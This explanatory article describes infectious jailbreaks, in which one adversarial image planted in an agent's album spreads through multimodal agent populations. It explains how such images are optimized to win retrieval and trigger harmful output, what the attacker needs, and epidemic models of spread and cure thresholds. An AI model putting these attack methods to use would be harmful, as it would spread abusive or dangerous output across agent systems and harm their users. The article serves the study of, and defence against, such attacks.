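# Infectious jailbreaks: how one adversarial image can spread through a population of multimodal AI agents, and when a cure can stop it

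## What is an infectious jailbreak?

An infectious jailbreak is an attack on a group of AI agents that exchange images. The attacker prepares one image and puts it in the memory of one agent. The image makes that agent produce harmful output and send the image to other agents, which store it and do the same. The attacker does not need to do anything further. Gu, Zheng and colleagues introduced the term in *Agent Smith* (2024) and demonstrated the attack in simulated populations of up to a million agents.

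The terms come from epidemiology and can be misleading. The "virus" is a picture with carefully chosen pixel values, and all the harm comes from how an AI model reacts to them. The image file contains no program, so it is not malware in the ordinary sense.

### The parts of a multimodal agent

A language model takes in text and returns text, and a multimodal model can also take in images. A multimodal agent is a program built on such a model, with a memory and the ability to send messages or call tools. Agents can, for example, browse the web or use a command-line terminal, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

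Each agent in *Agent Smith* has four parts. The first is a multimodal model, by default the openly available LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The second is a text history of the agent's most recent exchanges, three in the standard set-up. The third is an album of images the agent has seen recently, usually ten. The history and album are fixed-length queues, so each new item pushes out the oldest. The fourth is a retrieval module, which chooses an image from the album to suit what the agent is about to discuss.

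Each agent also has a role. Gu and colleagues drew the characters' traits from an open dataset on the video game *Animal Crossing*, so one agent is Xar, a snooty frog interested in nature, and the albums contain pictures of toasters and kimono stands. This variety matters because agents with different characters and histories write different things, so an image that works only in certain conversations will not spread far.

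The agents talk in pairs. The questioner sends a question and an image from its album, and the answerer replies and saves the image in its own album. A malicious image makes a chatbot without memory misbehave once, but an agent that has saved the image can send it to another agent in a later conversation.

### Jailbreaks and adversarial images

Developers train their models to decline certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that this training was meant to prevent. The word comes from unlocking restricted phones, according to *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023). Early chatbot jailbreaks were mostly hand-written prompts that drew the model into a role or distracted it. LLaVA-1.5 has some safety training. When Gu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version 574 harmful strings from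 a standard test set, they judged that it violated its training on only 28. They chose the targets for their attack from the rest.

The attack relies on an adversarial image, which is a picture altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model reacts to it as the attacker wants. The best-known demonstration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It changed an image classifier's label for a picture of a panda by shifting the picture's pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

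Their explanation of why such a small change is enough starts with arithmetic. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of all the pixel values. The attacker moves every value by the same tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so every move raises the sum. With n values and weights of average size m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. Because n is very large, this rise can be large even when ε is too small for anyone to notice.

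A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If, for illustration, every weight has size 0.01 and every number moves by 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift it by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why ordinary noise rarely disturbs a model but a calculated change does. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It shows how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen output, and a computer can calculate it for all pixels in one pass.

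It is an open question whether this explanation is right for real networks, but *Agent Smith* does not depend on it. In the measurements reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), networks behaved less linearly in the adversarial direction than in random ones, which contradicts the explanation's central assumption that a network behaves like a weighted sum near a given picture. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), found no consensus on the cause.

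There is stronger evidence that such images exist. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a broad class of image-processing networks with random weights, a single step along the gradient reverses the network's decision with at least 95% probability. The change needed is roughly the size of the image divided by the square root of the number of input values, which is close to the smallest possible. Their theorem covers untrained networks that sort inputs into two classes, so the evidence for a model like LLaVA is still experimental.

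Qi and colleagues supplied some of that evidence. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and adjusted the pixels of a panda picture over 5,000 steps, each time making a multimodal model slightly more likely to produce those sentences. When they placed the finished image before requests that the model would normally refuse, the model complied with many of them, including one for instructions for murder, a subject that the 66 sentences did not cover. They saw the effect in three models.

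An infectious attack needs this kind of generality because the attacker cannot control what the agents will be discussing when the image appears.

Agents also exchange text, but an adversarial image is easier to optimize. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, which is not possible with separate words. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, a search for adversarial text of equivalent length took about 12 times as much computation. An image also gives the attacker far more possibilities to search. One of their models represents a 224-by-224 image internally in the space of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Thirty-two tokens of text allow about 10^128 combinations, while the pixels of the image allow about 10^362,507.

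### White-box access

An attacker needs a model's internal weights to compute a gradient through it. In the literature on infectious jailbreaks, having those weights is called white-box access. NIST defines the term more strictly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and would class an attacker who has the weights but not the data as "gray-box".

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has white-box access to only one agent. For example, an attacker who hosts one of the agents in an open system can read its model, retrieval module and memory. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) makes the same assumption and describes it as easy to satisfy in practice.

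The assumption that the attacker knows one agent's internals is stronger than it sounds. In the standard simulations, all the agents run on the same model and use the same retrieval encoders, and differ only in their roles and memories, so an attacker who knows the internals of one agent knows those of every agent, apart from their memories. Gu and colleagues also tested a population split evenly between two models, and computed the image against both. The assumption would be much stronger for a population running on models whose weights the attacker cannot obtain.

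### Choosing an image by comparing vectors

Before asking a question, an agent writes a short plan, such as a wish to show the cushion from its album. The retrieval module then uses CLIP to find the image that fits the plan. CLIP is a pair of neural networks that turn texts and images into vectors (lists of numbers), so that a text and a picture of the same thing get similar vectors. All vectors have length 1. An image's score is the dot product of its vector and the plan's vector, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The module returns the image with the highest score.

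Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. The first stands for "soft furnishings", the second for "music", and the third for the stock wording that agents repeat in every plan, something like "I would like to select the image of". A plan about the cushion has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), and a plan about the piano has (0, 0.6, 0.8).

| Image in the album | Vector | Score for the cushion plan | Score for the piano plan |
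|---|---|---|---|
| Cushion | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Piano | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Toaster | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The cushion plan retrieves the cushion and the piano plan the piano. The toaster loses both times.

Now suppose an attacker alters the toaster picture. Small pixel changes can move the output of CLIP's image encoder, as they can with other neural networks. If they move the toaster's vector to (0, 0, 1), the picture still looks like a toaster, but it now scores 0.80 for either plan and beats the image that the agent was looking for. This works because the new vector points along the component that both plans share. Real plans don't overlap as neatly as these two, so Gu and colleagues computed their image against 512 recorded exchanges from a healthy population, hoping that it would also win for plans that nobody had written yet.

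### Two properties, and how they are connected

The attack therefore has two targets, the model and the retrieval module. Wu and colleagues call the corresponding properties *pathogenicity*, the ability to make an agent produce malicious output, and *contagiousness*, the ability to spread between agents. An adversarial image with both properties is a virus image. An infectious jailbreak occurs when a virus image enters a population of agents that store and share images.

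A virus image can trigger actions as well as offensive sentences. Many agents act by writing a line of structured text that other software interprets as a command, and the image can be designed to make an agent write such a line.

An image can have one of these two properties without the other. The panda picture of Qi and colleagues jailbreaks a model, but it wasn't designed to make agents choose it from an album. An agent with a virus image in its album may also still behave normally in a given round. Such an agent is a carrier, and Gu and colleagues count it as infected only if it also produces the harmful output. The proposed cure uses an image that spreads well but does no harm. If agents retrieve this image instead of the virus image, they will pass on the harmless one.

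The sources differ on how independent the properties are. Gu and colleagues treat carrying the image and showing symptoms as separate events, a simplification that makes their equations solvable. Wu and colleagues describe a loop in which harmful output enters the chat history, the history shapes the agent's next plan, and a plan influenced by harmful text matches the virus image more closely. If they are right, weakening either property also weakens the other, which would help a defender.

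### What the attacker saves

An attacker could instead jailbreak agents one at a time. At one agent per chat round, jailbreaking N agents would take at least N rounds, and the attacker would have to keep working throughout. Each agent's album is a short queue, so the agents attacked first lose the image while the attacker is still working on later ones. This limits how many agents the attacker can control at once, however long the attack continues.

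The attacker computes and plants an infectious image only once. The time it then takes to spread grows with the logarithm of the population, because in the early stages every carrier creates further carriers and their number multiplies by a roughly constant factor each round. A number that keeps doubling, for example, grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings, whether it starts from one or from a million. By the formula in *Agent Smith*, with perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more chat rounds than infecting a million, whereas attacking each agent individually would take 999 million more attacks.

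### Where the idea came from

Gu and colleagues, from Sea AI Lab, the National University of Singapore and Singapore Management University, posted their paper on 13 February 2024 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The title refers to Agent Smith, the character in *The Matrix* who turns other people into copies of himself. In their slides, Gu and colleagues ask whether someone could jailbreak a system of agents the same way.

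*Agent Smith* combined two lines of research. One was work on adversarial images as jailbreaks, including that of Qi and colleagues. The other was the simulation of small societies of agents, most notably *Generative Agents* by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023), which simulated a village where agents spread news by talking to one another. An attack might spread between agents in the same way. Wu and colleagues regard *Agent Smith* as the first infectious jailbreak against multi-agent systems.

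One claim from this research is that a single image can take over nearly every agent in a population. All the experiments used a single image, but not all of them started with just one infected agent. To reduce computation, Gu and colleagues began their million-agent run with copies of the image in 1,024 agents' albums.

The second claim is that a cure can provably restore the population. *Agent Smith* gives a condition under which a defence would make the infection die out, but leaves open how to build such a defence. Wu and colleagues proposed a cure image that spreads the same way as the virus, and proved that all infected agents recover given enough chat rounds. The proof applies to a simplified mathematical model of the spread, and it holds only if the cure converts infected agents more readily than the virus reinfects cured ones. Ma and colleagues object to calling this recovery. In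 their view, an agent that stops retrieving the virus image because it keeps retrieving the cure is just fixated on the cure instead, and a population of such agents ends up giving much the same responses.

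## How does one image pass from agent to agent?

The agents in Gu and colleagues' *Agent Smith* simulation only chat, two at a time. The simulation has no locations, unlike the village in *Generative Agents* (2023), and it pairs agents at random in every round, so any agent can meet any other.

Each agent's role description is a list of 14 properties in the prompt, including a name, a species, a hobby, a catchphrase and a favourite song. The simulation draws each property separately, so some combinations are odd. One agent, Samir N Hanan, is a male deer with a "Big Sister" personality.

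### One chat, step by step

At the start of a round, the simulation splits the agents at random into two equal groups, questioners and answerers, and gives each questioner one answerer. A population of 256 agents thus holds 128 chats per round. Each chat has four steps:

1. The questioner's model receives its role description, its recent chat history and a list of the names of the pictures in its album. It writes a plan that names the picture it would like to show. It sees no picture at this point.
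2. The retrieval module compares the plan with every picture in the album and returns the best match.
3. The questioner's model receives that picture, together with its role and history, and writes a question about it.
4. The answerer's model receives the same picture and the question, together with its own role and history, and writes a reply.

In a sample chat from the paper, a lion called Arvene plans to show a hanging terrarium and asks what plant is in it. A deer called Omarquy replies that it is a small potted plant with green leaves. Most of the experiments use a second set of instructions, which tell the agents to stay in character and give reasons, so their plans are longer and more varied. For example, a snooty mouse chooses a cushion and says it likes to unwind after a long day as the centre of attention.

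The model always writes the most probable next word, so the same role, history and picture always produce the same text.

The procedure has a gap between the second and third steps because the instructions for writing the question include neither the plan nor the list of album pictures. If the retrieval module returns a picture other than the terrarium, the model has nothing to compare it with, and the agents chat about that picture instead.

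### What each agent keeps

After the reply, both agents add the question and the answer to their text histories. Only the answerer adds the picture to its album. (A web summary by Gu and colleagues has the picture going into the questioner's album instead. This looks like a slip, because the questioner already has the picture, and the paper's algorithm and diagram both give it to the answerer.)

The virus image therefore passes only from the agent that asks to the agent that answers. A carrier asks in about half of the rounds, so it can pass the image on only in those. Gu and colleagues chose this one-way rule to make the attack harder.

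The history and the album are both queues, but the history turns over faster. Every agent has one chat per round, so a history of three exchanges covers the last three rounds. An album receives a picture only when its owner answers. A new picture in a ten-image album drops out after ten more arrive, which takes 20 rounds on average. An agent can therefore lose a harmful exchange from its history and still hold the picture that caused it.

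A virus image enters the album as its newest picture and moves towards the oldest end as other pictures arrive. Ma and colleagues use this movement when they try to find and delete it. The retrieval module scores every picture in the album regardless of position, so the image is as likely to be retrieved in its last round there as in its first.

The published procedure also has no check for duplicates, so a carrier that answers another carrier receives a second copy as its newest image, and the wait for the image to drop out starts again. Once carriers are common, agents should rarely lose the image for good.

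### Three conditions for an ideal virus image

The attacker chooses a harmful text in advance and makes an image for that text. Gu and colleagues use the same text as both question and answer, so in a fully infected chat the two agents write the same sentence. An ideal virus image would meet three conditions for any pair of agents:

- **Retrieval:** if the image is in the questioner's album, the module returns it, whatever the plan.
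- **Harmful question:** when the questioner's model sees the image, it writes the chosen text, whatever is in its history.
- **Harmful answer:** when the answerer's model sees the image and the harmful question, it also writes the chosen text, whatever is in its history.

No real image meets these conditions for every possible plan and history, so the equations in *Agent Smith* use probabilities. β is the chance that a carrier acting as questioner passes the image to a clean answerer, and α is the chance that a carrier produces the harmful text in a given round. Both equal 1 for an ideal image. A third probability, γ, is the chance that a carrier loses the image from its album.

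### Why an image can travel silently

Retrieval alone is enough to make an image spread. Once the module returns it, the questioner sends it with the question and the answerer stores it, regardless of what either of them writes. In their simulations, Gu and colleagues measure β as how often a carrier's retrieval module returns the virus image. The other two conditions determine whether the agents that handle the image also produce the harmful text.

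An image that met only the retrieval condition would spread through a population without any visible effect. Something close to this happened in three runs where the attack could alter only a very narrow strip around the edge of the picture. Retrieval stayed high in all three, so the image kept spreading, but the share of agents producing the harmful text rose very slowly in one run, dropped suddenly in another and stayed low in the third. Gu and colleagues suggest that the agents' conversations gradually became too different from the ones used to make the image.

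The figures understate how harmful the agents' outputs were in these runs, because the simulation counts an output as harmful only if it matches the chosen text exactly. Many outputs came close, with some replacing a word or two and others adding an unrelated sentence, such as a request to name the colour of the sky. On an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the outputs in the three runs averaged 0.95, 0.63 and 0.58. The image spread further than the exact text, but much of what the agents wrote was still abusive or dangerous.

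Wu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which harmful text in an agent's history makes its next plan match the virus image more closely. In these runs, retrieval stayed high even where the exact harmful text was uncommon, so the loop probably isn't necessary for the image to spread. It may still help, since the histories contained plenty of text that was nearly the same. When Ma and colleagues had an infected agent play several different characters, its plans could still vary from one character to the next, but the module kept returning the same picture. This also suggests that the loop isn't needed, since the image seems to match plans in general, whether or not they become alike.

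### How the attacker makes the image

Gu and colleagues used a calculation to produce the image that infected agents. They also tried the simplest approach, writing instructions on a picture that told the agent to select it and repeat the harmful text, and they tried planting a persuasive message in an agent's chat history. Neither method infected any agents.

The calculation requires examples of chats between uninfected agents, so Gu and colleagues ran a population of 64 for 32 rounds and recorded 1,024 chats. They used 512 to make the image and the rest to check it. Each record contains the plan, the question and both agents' histories, so a computer can reconstruct the model's input at each step and calculate what would have happened with a different image.

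The computer starts from an ordinary picture and calculates three scores, one for each condition: how well the picture matches the recorded plans, how likely the model is to write the harmful text as the questioner, and how likely it is to do so as the answerer. Each score is an average over the records. The computer then adjusts the pixels slightly to improve the three scores combined, and repeats this many times. Because the same pixels have to work for all the records, the changes that accumulate are those that help in most of the conversations.

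The calculation differs slightly from the conditions because the answerer in the records is replying to an ordinary question, not a harmful one. The calculation therefore searches for an image that produces the harmful answer after any question, which is harder. In the simulations, the resulting image also worked when the question was the harmful text.

The retrieval score has a simple geometric meaning. Averaging the dot products for all 512 plans gives

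(p₁·v + p₂·v + … + p₅₁₂·v) / 512 = p̄·v,

where v is the image's vector, p₁ to p₅₁₂ are the plans' vectors and p̄ is their average. To match many plans well on average, the image only has to point in the direction of the average plan. In the earlier three-number example, the cushion plan was (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the piano plan (0, 0.6, 0.8), so their average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.8). An image whose vector points that way scores about 0.91 for either plan, while the altered toaster, which used only the wording common to both plans, scored 0.80.

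If a few plans are unlike the rest, the average plan barely reflects them, and an ordinary picture may match them better than the virus image does. Gu and colleagues allow for this when they test versions of the image on the chats they set aside. Among the versions that reliably trigger the harmful text, they keep the one whose lowest match score with any plan is highest. They then release it into a new population with roles and albums they did not use to make it.

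Research on search engines provides independent evidence that one picture can match many queries. In spaces with many dimensions, some points happen to lie unusually close to a large number of others, which is called hubness. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) created such points deliberately by moving a picture's vector towards the average of 100 randomly chosen captions. They then added the altered picture to a collection and searched it with 25,000 captions. The altered picture came first for more than 21,000 of them, compared with 102 for the most successful unaltered picture.

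The picture was harder to retrieve from a collection of 5,000 than it would have been from an album of ten, but retrieval was all it had to achieve. A virus image must use the same pixels both to be retrieved and to trigger the harmful text, and improving one can weaken the other. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that a cure image, which doesn't have to trigger anything, is easier to make than a virus image.

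### A changed border or faint changes everywhere

Gu and colleagues limit the alterations in two alternative ways so that people are less likely to notice them.

In a border attack, only a thin frame around the edge of the image changes, but its pixels can take any colour. The images measure 336 by 336 pixels, so a frame six pixels wide covers about 7% of the area, or roughly 24,000 colour values. In a pixel attack, all of the roughly 339,000 colour values can change, but only slightly, for example by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

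The word "imperceptible" fits the pixel attack better than the border attack. The border's strip of arbitrary colours is visible to anyone who looks for it, although a casual viewer might take it for a decorative frame or a compression fault. Cropping out the border would also remove every altered pixel, while a cropped image from a pixel attack would still contain alterations, though they might work less well.

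Systems often process pictures when they store or send them. Gu and colleagues therefore made versions of the image while randomly resizing, mirroring and compressing it, which favoured alterations that survive such processing.

### Four agents, three rounds

The example below is invented, but its names and pictures come from *Agent Smith*. To keep it short, each album holds three pictures instead of ten. The oldest is on the left. The attacker has just put the virus image in Xar's album, and the retrieval module returns that image whenever the agent holding it asks a question.

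| Agent | Before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xar | toaster, kimono stand, **virus** | toaster, kimono stand, **virus** | kimono stand, **virus**, bench | **virus**, bench, **virus** |
| Arvene | terrarium, bathtub, piano | bathtub, piano, **virus** | bathtub, piano, **virus** | bathtub, piano, **virus** |
| Omarquy | bench, parasol, gears | bench, parasol, gears | bench, parasol, gears | parasol, gears, **virus** |
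| Samir | cushion, bell, carpet | bell, carpet, parasol | carpet, parasol, **virus** | carpet, parasol, **virus** |

In round 1, Xar questions Arvene. Xar plans to show the toaster, but the module returns the virus image. Xar writes the harmful text as its question, and Arvene writes it as the answer. Arvene then stores the image, and the terrarium drops out of its album. Arvene produces the harmful text before the image reaches its album because the model reacts to the picture it receives, not stored ones. Meanwhile, Omarquy shows Samir a parasol, and they have an ordinary chat.

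In round 2, Omarquy questions Xar about a picture of a bench. Xar is a carrier, but its model receives only that picture, so it answers normally and Omarquy stays uninfected. The bench picture enters Xar's album and pushes out the toaster picture. Arvene questions Samir, both write the harmful text, and Samir becomes the third carrier.

In round 3, Arvene questions Xar and they both write the harmful text. Xar now has two copies of the image. With only one, it would have lost the image the next time it answered a clean questioner. Samir questions Omarquy, but this time the image doesn't trigger the harmful text. Samir asks about the colours in the picture, and Omarquy describes them. Omarquy still stores the image.

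All four agents are now carriers, but Omarquy has never written anything harmful, so someone reading only the chats would count just three affected agents.

For an ideal image, α equals 1 even though a carrier that is looking at a bench, as Xar was in round 2, answers normally. On average, half the carriers ask questions in a given round, and with an ideal image each of them causes both itself and its answerer to write the harmful text. The expected number of agents writing the text therefore equals the number of carriers at the start of the round, although they are not all the same agents.

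### What the attacker must have

The attacker needs the weights of two networks, the shared multimodal model and the retrieval encoder. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows both the encoder's structure and its exact parameters. The attacker does not need to know what pictures are in other agents' albums. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about search engines, where an altered picture that lies close to most queries will tend to rank above other pictures, whatever they are.

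The third requirement is sample chats. An attacker who controls one agent sees one chat per round, so collecting 512 chats would take 512 rounds. Running and recording a private population would be quicker, and Gu and colleagues in effect did this. Their recordings were unusually good samples, however, because the agents they later attacked had roles and albums that were new but came from the same pools. An attacker facing an unfamiliar system would have to guess its instructions and what its agents discuss. An image made with fewer sample chats is generally less effective, though it may still infect a large share of the population.

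Finally, the attacker must be able to put the image into the album of one agent, which Wu and colleagues call "Patient Zero". The attacker cannot influence which agents Patient Zero meets afterwards.

An attacker may not always need the weights. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) describes an attack that uses stand-in models to alter images and plant false memories in agents, but those images do not have to spread from one agent to the next.

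## How fast does it spread, and when does it die out?

Gu and colleagues model the spread with an equation that tracks the share of agents carrying the virus image from one chat round to the next. The equation predicts how quickly that share grows, where it levels off and when it falls to zero. It overestimates how fast the image spreads, and its treatment of recovery doesn't fit agents with albums. Its condition for the spread dying out is more reliable, but also has an exception.

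### Three probabilities

In the equation, α is the chance that a carrier produces the harmful output in a given round, β is the chance that it passes the image to a clean answerer when it asks a question, and γ is the chance that it loses the image in a given round.

Let c(t) be the share of agents that are carriers at the start of round t. The share producing the harmful output in that round is α × c(t). For example, if 60% of agents are carriers and α is 0.95, 57% of agents produce the harmful output.

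α has no other role in the equation, so it affects how much harm the carriers do but not how many there are. A defence that only made models refuse more often would reduce the harmful output and leave the image spreading at the same speed. (The feedback loop that Wu and colleagues describe would change this.)

In practice all three values can drift as conversations change. Gu and colleagues treat them as averages over time.

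### One round of spread

Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are carriers, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. The 1,000 agents form 500 chats. The image can spread only in chats where the questioner is a carrier and the answerer is clean. Because the pairing is random, about 10% × 90% = 9% of the chats, or 45, are like this. The image passes in 80% of those, which creates 36 new carriers, and 10 of the original 100 carriers lose the image. The next round starts with 100 − 10 + 36 = 126 carriers.

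The same steps with symbols give the general rule:

c(t+1) = (1 − γ) × c(t) + β × c(t) × (1 − c(t)) / 2

The first term represents the carriers that keep the image, and the second represents new carriers. The factor of one half arises because N agents hold only N/2 chats, and the image can travel in only one direction in each. If answerers could also infect questioners, the factor would disappear and the image would spread about twice as fast in the early rounds.

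The rule gives the expected result of a round. In a large population with many carriers, chance makes little difference to the total. It matters a great deal at the start, when there is only one carrier. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that carrier has a 40% chance of passing the image on in a given round and a 10% chance of losing it. After one round there are no carriers with probability 0.06, one with probability 0.58 and two with probability 0.36. If q is the chance that the image eventually disappears when it starts with one carrier, then

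q = 0.06 + 0.58q + 0.36q²,

because two carriers must both fail independently. The solution is q = 1/6. An attack that the equation predicts will succeed would therefore fail by bad luck about one time in six. An attacker who planted three copies with different agents would reduce that to one in 216. This calculation is not in *Agent Smith*, where the equation assumes a population large enough for chance to average out.

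### A formula for the whole curve

The rule above gives one round at a time. To get a formula for any round, Gu and colleagues replace the separate rounds with continuous time:

dc/dt = β × c × (1 − c) / 2 − γ × c

The left-hand side is the rate at which the share of carriers changes. Epidemiologists use an equation of the same form, called the SIS ("susceptible, infected, susceptible") model, for infections that people can catch again after recovering. The version in the Institute for Disease Modeling's *SIS model with no demographics* matches this one if its transmission rate is β/2.

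When β is greater than 2γ, the solution is easiest to read with two abbreviations. Let L = 1 − 2γ/β and r = β/2 − γ. Then

c(t) = L / (1 + (L/c(0) − 1) × e^(−rt)).

This is an S-shaped curve. While carriers are rare, their number grows by a constant factor per round because almost every answerer they meet is clean. Growth slows as more answerers have the image, and the share of carriers approaches L.

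L is the level at which gains and losses balance. In each round, a carrier has a chance γ of losing the image and creates β(1 − c)/2 new carriers on average. These are equal when c = 1 − 2γ/β. The starting share affects how long the population takes to reach this level, but not the level itself.

Gu and colleagues illustrate this with α = 0.95, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The share of carriers levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%, and 95% of carriers produce the harmful output, so the infection ratio settles at 71.25%. If half the agents are carriers at the start, the round-by-round rule gives a share of 55% after one round, 59.4% after two and 73.8% after ten. If every agent is a carrier at the start, the share falls to 90%, then 84.6%, and keeps falling towards 75%.

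### The threshold

If β is at most 2γ, carriers recover faster than new ones appear, so the share of carriers falls towards zero from any starting level. Gu and colleagues propose that a defence works if it makes retrieval unreliable enough, or recovery fast enough, that β ≤ 2γ.

Epidemiologists usually express such a threshold as a reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one case causes in a population with no other cases. An epidemic model from Northwestern University calculates it by multiplying the transmission rate by the number of susceptible people and dividing by the recovery rate. Here, a carrier keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, asks the question in half of them, and passes the image on with probability β each time. The reproduction number is therefore

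R = β / (2γ),

and the image dies out if R is at most 1. The plateau is 1 − 1/R.

Starting from the paper's example, the table shows what happens if a defence lowers β and leaves the other values alone.

| β | R | Early growth per round | Plateau, carriers | Plateau, harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 30% | 75% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 10% | 50% | 48% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 5% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

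Halving the transmission probability slows the spread considerably, but half the population still ends up carrying the image. A defence that looks good in a short test of 20 rounds may only have delayed the spread.

Crossing the threshold narrowly isn't much use either, because carriers then disappear slowly. Suppose every agent starts as a carrier and γ is 0.1. With β = 0.2, exactly at the threshold, about 9% of agents are still carriers after 100 rounds. With β = 0.1, about 0.3% are, but a population of a million would still need more than 250 rounds before the expected number of carriers fell below one.

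### How many rounds the spread takes

The formula also gives the time needed to reach a chosen share of carriers, C, from a single carrier among N agents:

T = (1/r) × [ln N + ln(C × L / (L − C))]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Only the first term in the brackets depends on the size of the population, so multiplying the population by 1,000 adds a fixed number of rounds. With perfect transmission and no recovery (β = 1 and γ = 0), r is 0.5 and this adds 2 × ln 1,000, or about 14 rounds. Gu and colleagues give this figure for going from a million agents to a billion.

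The correct figure for a thousandfold increase in the simulated chats is about 17 rounds, because an agent that receives the image has to wait until the next round to pass it on. The differential equation treats time as continuous, so new carriers start infecting others immediately. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the number of carriers at first grows 1.5-fold per round in the simulation, compared with e^0.5-fold, or about 1.65-fold, in the equation. At the simulation's rate, a thousandfold increase takes ln 1,000 / ln 1.5 ≈ 17 rounds.

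The difference adds up over a whole outbreak. This table gives the first round in which at least half the agents are carriers, starting from one:

| Method | One million agents | One billion agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | 28 | 42 | 14 |
| Round-by-round rule | 34 | 51 | 17 |

The correction doesn't weaken the main claim, because the time still grows with the logarithm of the population. It also doesn't change the plateau or the threshold, because both depend only on whether gains equal losses, which is the same under both methods.

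### Does the equation describe real agents?

Gu and colleagues report that their theory's curves fit those from a simulated population of 16,384. This simulation appears to use preset probabilities instead of agents running on a model. Each set of curves varies the starting share, α, β or γ and holds the others at round values such as 0.95 and 0.8. With LLaVA agents, nobody can set these values directly, because they result from how the image, the model and the albums interact. The instructions published with the code cover simulations with LLaVA agents and a notebook for plotting infection curves, but no separate program for this comparison.

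If the probabilities were preset, the match shows that the algebra is right and that 16,384 agents are enough for chance to average out, but it can't show that real agents behave as if α, β and γ were constant.

The million-agent simulation allows a better check, since its agents did run on LLaVA. It began with the virus image in one of every 1,024 albums. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the round-by-round rule predicts that 96.25% of agents will be carriers at the start of round 22, while the differential equation predicts 98.3%. In the simulation, 96.23% produced the harmful output in that round. The close match is partly luck and depends on numbering the rounds from zero, as the paper does. Counting one round earlier or later would change the rule's prediction to 93.0% or 98.1%. Still, the result suggests that the virus image spread almost as an ideal one would.

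The way an album loses an image explains why γ = 0 should work even though albums do push images out.

### The threshold for an album of B images

The following calculation, which is not in *Agent Smith*, replaces the paper's abstract recovery probability with the album's actual rule to find out how attractive an image must be to spread.

A virus image that enters a full album of B images drops out after the album's owner has answered B more times.

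An agent is equally likely to ask or answer in any round. While it is answering B times, it also asks B times on average. In each of those asking turns, it passes on the virus image with probability β. While carriers are rare, nearly all the recipients are clean, so one copy of the image produces on average

R = β × B

further copies before it drops out. The threshold is R = 1, or β = 1/B. For an album of ten, an image that agents retrieve in more than 10% of their asking turns will tend to spread. For an album of two, the figure is 50%.

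If an agent chose from its album at random, it would pick any particular image with probability 1/B, which is exactly the threshold. The two match because every chat adds one image to an album and pushes one out, so across the population the number of copies made equals the number lost, and the average image makes one copy of itself before it disappears. To stop the virus image from spreading, a defence has to make it no more likely to be retrieved than an average image.

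When albums hold ten images, a virus image that agents retrieve every time has a reproduction number of 10. If agents checked incoming pictures and refused to store suspicious ones, they would have to reject at least nine of every ten copies of the virus image to bring that number down to 1 or lower. A filter that caught 80% would leave it at 2, and the image would still spread.

Deleting the image from albums is also difficult. With perfect retrieval, the condition β ≤ 2γ requires γ to be at least 0.5, so the agents would have to clear the image from at least half of all carriers in every round.

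A shorter album lowers R but doesn't by itself stop a well-made image. In an album of one, the agent has only one picture to retrieve, so β and R are both 1. The image wouldn't tend to multiply, but the agent would have almost no visual memory. In an album of two, the smallest that Gu and colleagues tested, a perfectly retrieved image has R = 2.

Album length also affects β, because a longer album contains more pictures that might match a plan better than the virus image does. Gu and colleagues say this is why the image sometimes spread slightly more slowly with albums of ten than with smaller ones. Longer albums therefore help an attacker only if the virus image still matches plans better than the added pictures do.

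The calculation also applies to harmless pictures. If one happened to suit many plans, it would multiply without an attacker, and the others would gradually disappear. A cure image can spread the same way, but whether it displaces the virus depends on how the two compete.

### Why carriers rarely recover

An image stays in an album of size B for 2B rounds on average, so the natural recovery probability is γ = 1/(2B). Then β/(2γ) equals β × B, which gives the same threshold as the album calculation. But it gives the wrong plateau. With perfect retrieval, the equation predicts that carriers will level off at 90% for albums of ten and at 50% for albums of two. In the simulations by Gu and colleagues, the share of agents producing the harmful output in a single round passed 90% for both album sizes.

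A constant γ wrongly gives a newly arrived image the same chance of dropping out as an old one. In an album of ten, a new image stays until ten more arrive. Most copies are new during the early spread, so hardly any drop out, which is why γ = 0 works so well for the million-agent simulation up to round 22. With perfect retrieval, tracking each copy's position in the queue gives early growth of about 1.50-fold per round, compared with 1.45-fold for a constant γ of 0.05.

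The other problem appears later, when carriers are common and often receive repeat copies of the virus image. A carrier becomes clean only after receiving B other pictures in a row.

That makes it possible to calculate a better plateau. If the share of carriers has settled at c, each picture an agent receives is the virus image with probability β × c. The agent is clean only if none of its last B pictures was the virus image, which has probability (1 − βc)^B. The share of clean agents is also 1 − c, so

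1 − c = (1 − βc)^B.

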